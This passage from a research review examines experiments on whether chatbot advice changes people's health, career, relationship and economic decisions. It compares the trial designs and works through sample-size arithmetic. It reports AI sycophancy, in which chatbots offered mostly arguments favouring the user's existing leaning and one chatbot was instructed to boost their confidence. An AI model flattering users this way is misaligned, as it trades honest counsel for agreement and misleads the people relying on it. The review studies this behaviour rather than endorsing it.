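In a UK AI Security Institute trial in July 2025, Luettgau and colleagues had 2,302 UK residents talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Eight groups discussed real problems with their health, career or relationships, with the model's instructions varying between groups, and a ninth discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people in the first eight groups said they had followed the model's advice.

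More than 60% of people given the highest-stakes advice reported following it, as did 62% of those who had rated their problem's severity as "very high". However, most of the problems were fairly minor, so these rates come from a small part of the sample.

In the hobby group, 59.5% also said they had followed the model's advice, so much of the 75.6% rate may reflect how readily people say yes to such a question, or how easy chatbot suggestions are to carry out, rather than influence. Every group had a chat, so the 16-point difference between the two kinds of conversation doesn't show how many people did something they wouldn't otherwise have done. People more often followed advice that had surprised them, which suggests some real influence, since the opposite would be more likely if they had only been reporting what they already planned to do. But this is a correlation, and it relies on people's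 own accounts.

Following the advice brought no clear benefit. People who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse straight after the chat than people who had discussed hobbies, but there was no difference after two to three weeks. People who followed advice about a personal problem reported better well-being than those who didn't, but so did people who followed advice about hobbies. People who are ready to make changes may be more likely to follow advice and more likely to feel better.

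The trial had no human advisers. Luettgau and colleagues call the rate surprising because earlier research found that people follow human advice selectively, but people in those studies faced different questions. The same participants might have followed a friend's advice as often as GPT-4o's, or more often, after a 20-minute conversation.

### A sycophantic model that made choices less extreme

If models mostly side with the asker, they would likely push people further in the direction they already lean. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested this with about 1,500 Americans and 30 decisions, mostly standard tasks from economics. In one task, participants had $3 and chose how much to send to a stranger.

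Each participant did ten of the tasks. They first said which way they were leaning, such as towards sending "little or nothing" or "a substantial amount". The software then assigned them at random to no chat, a chat with an ordinary chatbot, or a chat with one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. The outcome was the gap between the two sides:

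gap = average choice of people leaning towards more − average choice of people leaning towards less

The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the participant's leaning than against it. Yet it brought the two sides closer together. The table shows the changes relative to no chat, in standard deviations of people's choices.

| Chatbot | People leaning towards more | People leaning towards less | Change in the gap |
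|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −0.11 | +0.10 | −0.22 |
| More sycophantic | −0.01 | +0.02 | −0.03 |

The gap was 1.03 standard deviations without a chat, so the ordinary chatbot narrowed it by about a fifth. But 82% of the 249 experts Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would widen the gap.

Their explanation is that the chatbot's arguments contained useful information, and that people were most likely to have missed the arguments against their own leaning. Suppose someone leaning towards the job offer hears five reasons to take it and three to stay, which is about the chatbot's ratio. If they had already thought of all five reasons to take it but only one of the reasons to stay, the conversation gives them two new reasons, both for staying. Conlon and Schwardmann add that some flattery may make people more willing to listen, and that people may discount praise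 they expect from a chatbot.

Several results fit this account. In tasks with a correct answer, people made smaller errors after talking to the ordinary chatbot, and in all kinds of task they became more certain of their choices. People don't seem to have been reacting against obvious flattery, because the more sycophantic chatbot should then have closed more of the gap, and it closed almost none. Extra thinking time doesn't seem to explain the results either, because its effect shouldn't depend on what the chatbot said. The gap closed less in tasks where the chatbot gave a larger share of supporting arguments.

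Random mistakes can also make two groups look more alike, especially when a task has only two options. Scoring the three two-option tasks by how certain people were, instead of what they chose, cut the overall effect to 0.13. Random mistakes wouldn't have made people more accurate, though, so they are unlikely to explain the remaining effect.

It is less clear that the same thing would happen with a decision about a partner. Many of the tasks depend on facts or calculations that a model can supply, such as how tax brackets work. When someone asks about a quarrel, the model has only their account of it, so it may be able to point out fewer facts they have overlooked. The experiment also had no human advisers, and a friend might moderate people's choices in the same way.

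### A brief shift in values

A conversation might also influence a decision without including a recommendation if it changes what the person cares about while deciding. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) tested this with 200 Americans who wrote advice on three real dilemmas from Reddit. One dilemma is close to the job-offer case. It involves a better-paid, more senior post in another city and a partner who likes the city where they live.

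After writing each piece of advice, participants filled in part of a standard questionnaire about their values. Before advising on the second dilemma, three-quarters of them talked to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash for up to ten minutes. The researchers had instructed the models to help people think and never to recommend an option. The rest read a fixed, AI-written text that restated the considerations already in the dilemma.

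The researchers scored how much weight each person gave to personal values, such as success and independence, over social ones, such as tradition and care for others. Compared with the reading group, the chat groups moved towards personal values by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale, or 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. Almost all of this shift came from people rating personal success and status higher, and they didn't report caring much less about others. The difference was gone by the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI.

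The direction of the shift fits the finding by Chen and colleagues that three models tended to choose growth over connection. But Rahman and colleagues didn't score which option people recommended, so it is unknown whether the chats led more of them to advise taking the job. The cause of the shift is also uncertain, because the chats took longer than the reading and the models could raise considerations that weren't in the fixed text. A longer text with the same new points might have had the same effect.

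An effect that fades by the next task would matter little to someone who decides over several weeks, but it could matter to someone who accepts an offer right after the chat or consults the model every evening until the deadline.

### Five days of advice

Most people who use a chatbot for advice can go back to it, and it may retain information about them. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, had 992 people discuss their relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. One version of the chatbot had no information about them, one received summaries of their earlier chats, and one received a profile based on a long survey.

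People became more willing to take the chatbot's advice over time, whichever version they had. On the first day, people with a personalised version were less willing than the others by 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations, and the fitted trends imply that half to three-quarters of that difference remained on the fifth day. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may find it intrusive when a chatbot seems to know them too soon. That can't explain the first-day result for the version with summaries, because it had no earlier chats to draw on that day. They acknowledge that its instructions to personalise may still have changed its replies.

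This seems to conflict with the UK trial, where giving GPT-4o personal information raised the rate at which people reported following its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. But the information in the UK trial included people's answers to questions about the area of life they wanted to discuss, which could make the advice more practical. The DeepMind profile covered matters such as hobbies, politics and personality. The UK trial also asked people weeks later what they had done, while the DeepMind study measured their attitude right after a chat.

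Repeated use could also affect decisions by changing whom people ask next. By the end of the five days, participants were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking friends, acquaintances or experts. Comfort with asking people had fallen in two groups but not in the group with survey profiles. Since everyone used a chatbot, the fall could have another cause, such as spending a week thinking about difficult relationships.

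### Why the results seem to conflict

Only the donation trial compared a model with human advisers.

| Study | Human advisers | Group without AI | What the researchers recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maier and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Division of a possible prize |
| Luettgau and colleagues | No | No, a chat about hobbies | Advice people said they had followed |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | No | Yes | Choices in 30 short tasks |
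| Rahman and colleagues | No | No, a text written by AI | Values and written advice |
| Akbulut and colleagues | No | No, an unpersonalised chatbot | Willingness to take up advice |

Even if three-quarters of people say they followed a model's advice, the advice may not have changed the average decision. In the donation trial, the model adapted its suggestions to each person, so someone who planned to give £30 might have been told that £30 was reasonable. That person could say they followed the advice even though it did not change how much they gave.

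A model could also make people's choices more alike without changing the average donation. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people who leaned towards more came down about as far as the others went up, so the average hardly moved. Maier and colleagues compared averages, which would not have shown whether the model made generous people a little less generous and the others a little more so. Another team could look for this in their public data by grouping people by the amount they first named. That would compare the model only with human advisers, because people without an adviser never named a first amount.

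Cheng and colleagues compared supportive replies with critical ones and found that the supportive replies left people more convinced that they were right. This seems to contradict the finding that a sycophantic chatbot moderates choices, but Conlon and Schwardmann would have reached a similar conclusion if they had compared only their two chatbots, since the gap was 0.18 standard deviations wider after the more sycophantic one. They also compared both chatbots with a no-chat group and found that neither made choices more extreme than they would have been without AI.

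### From a difference in advice to a difference in decisions

None of these trials gave people clearly different recommendations from a model and from a person. Maier and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Leib and colleagues that comes closer, in which advice that promoted dishonesty made people more dishonest whether it came from a human or an AI. They also cite a 2026 study by Babin and Chauhan in which human advice led to more generous behaviour in economic games than AI advice did. In both studies, people read the advice but couldn't reply to it. The first result suggests that what an adviser recommends can matter more than who the adviser is, but the second suggests this may not always hold.

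If a recommendation has the same effect whoever gives it, a simple product gives the size of the change:

difference in decisions = difference in how often each adviser recommends an option × effect of the recommendation

If a model recommends moving to 50 more people in a thousand than friends would, its advice differs from theirs by five percentage points. If 60% of people move when advised to move and 40% move when advised to stay, only about ten more people in the thousand would move (50 × 0.20), a difference of one percentage point.

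A trial comparing people who consulted a model with people who consulted friends would need about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-percentage-point difference. Maier and colleagues had about 150. It would be far easier to measure separately what each adviser recommends and how much a recommendation changes people's decisions. Written scenarios, or better, live conversations, can show how often each adviser recommends moving. A second trial could then randomly assign recommendations to undecided people, much as Levitt did with his coin. Detecting a 20-point effect would take only about 95 people in each group. If a model delivered the recommendation to half of each group and a person delivered it to the other half, the trial would also begin to test whether the source matters, although detecting a small difference would take a larger trial.
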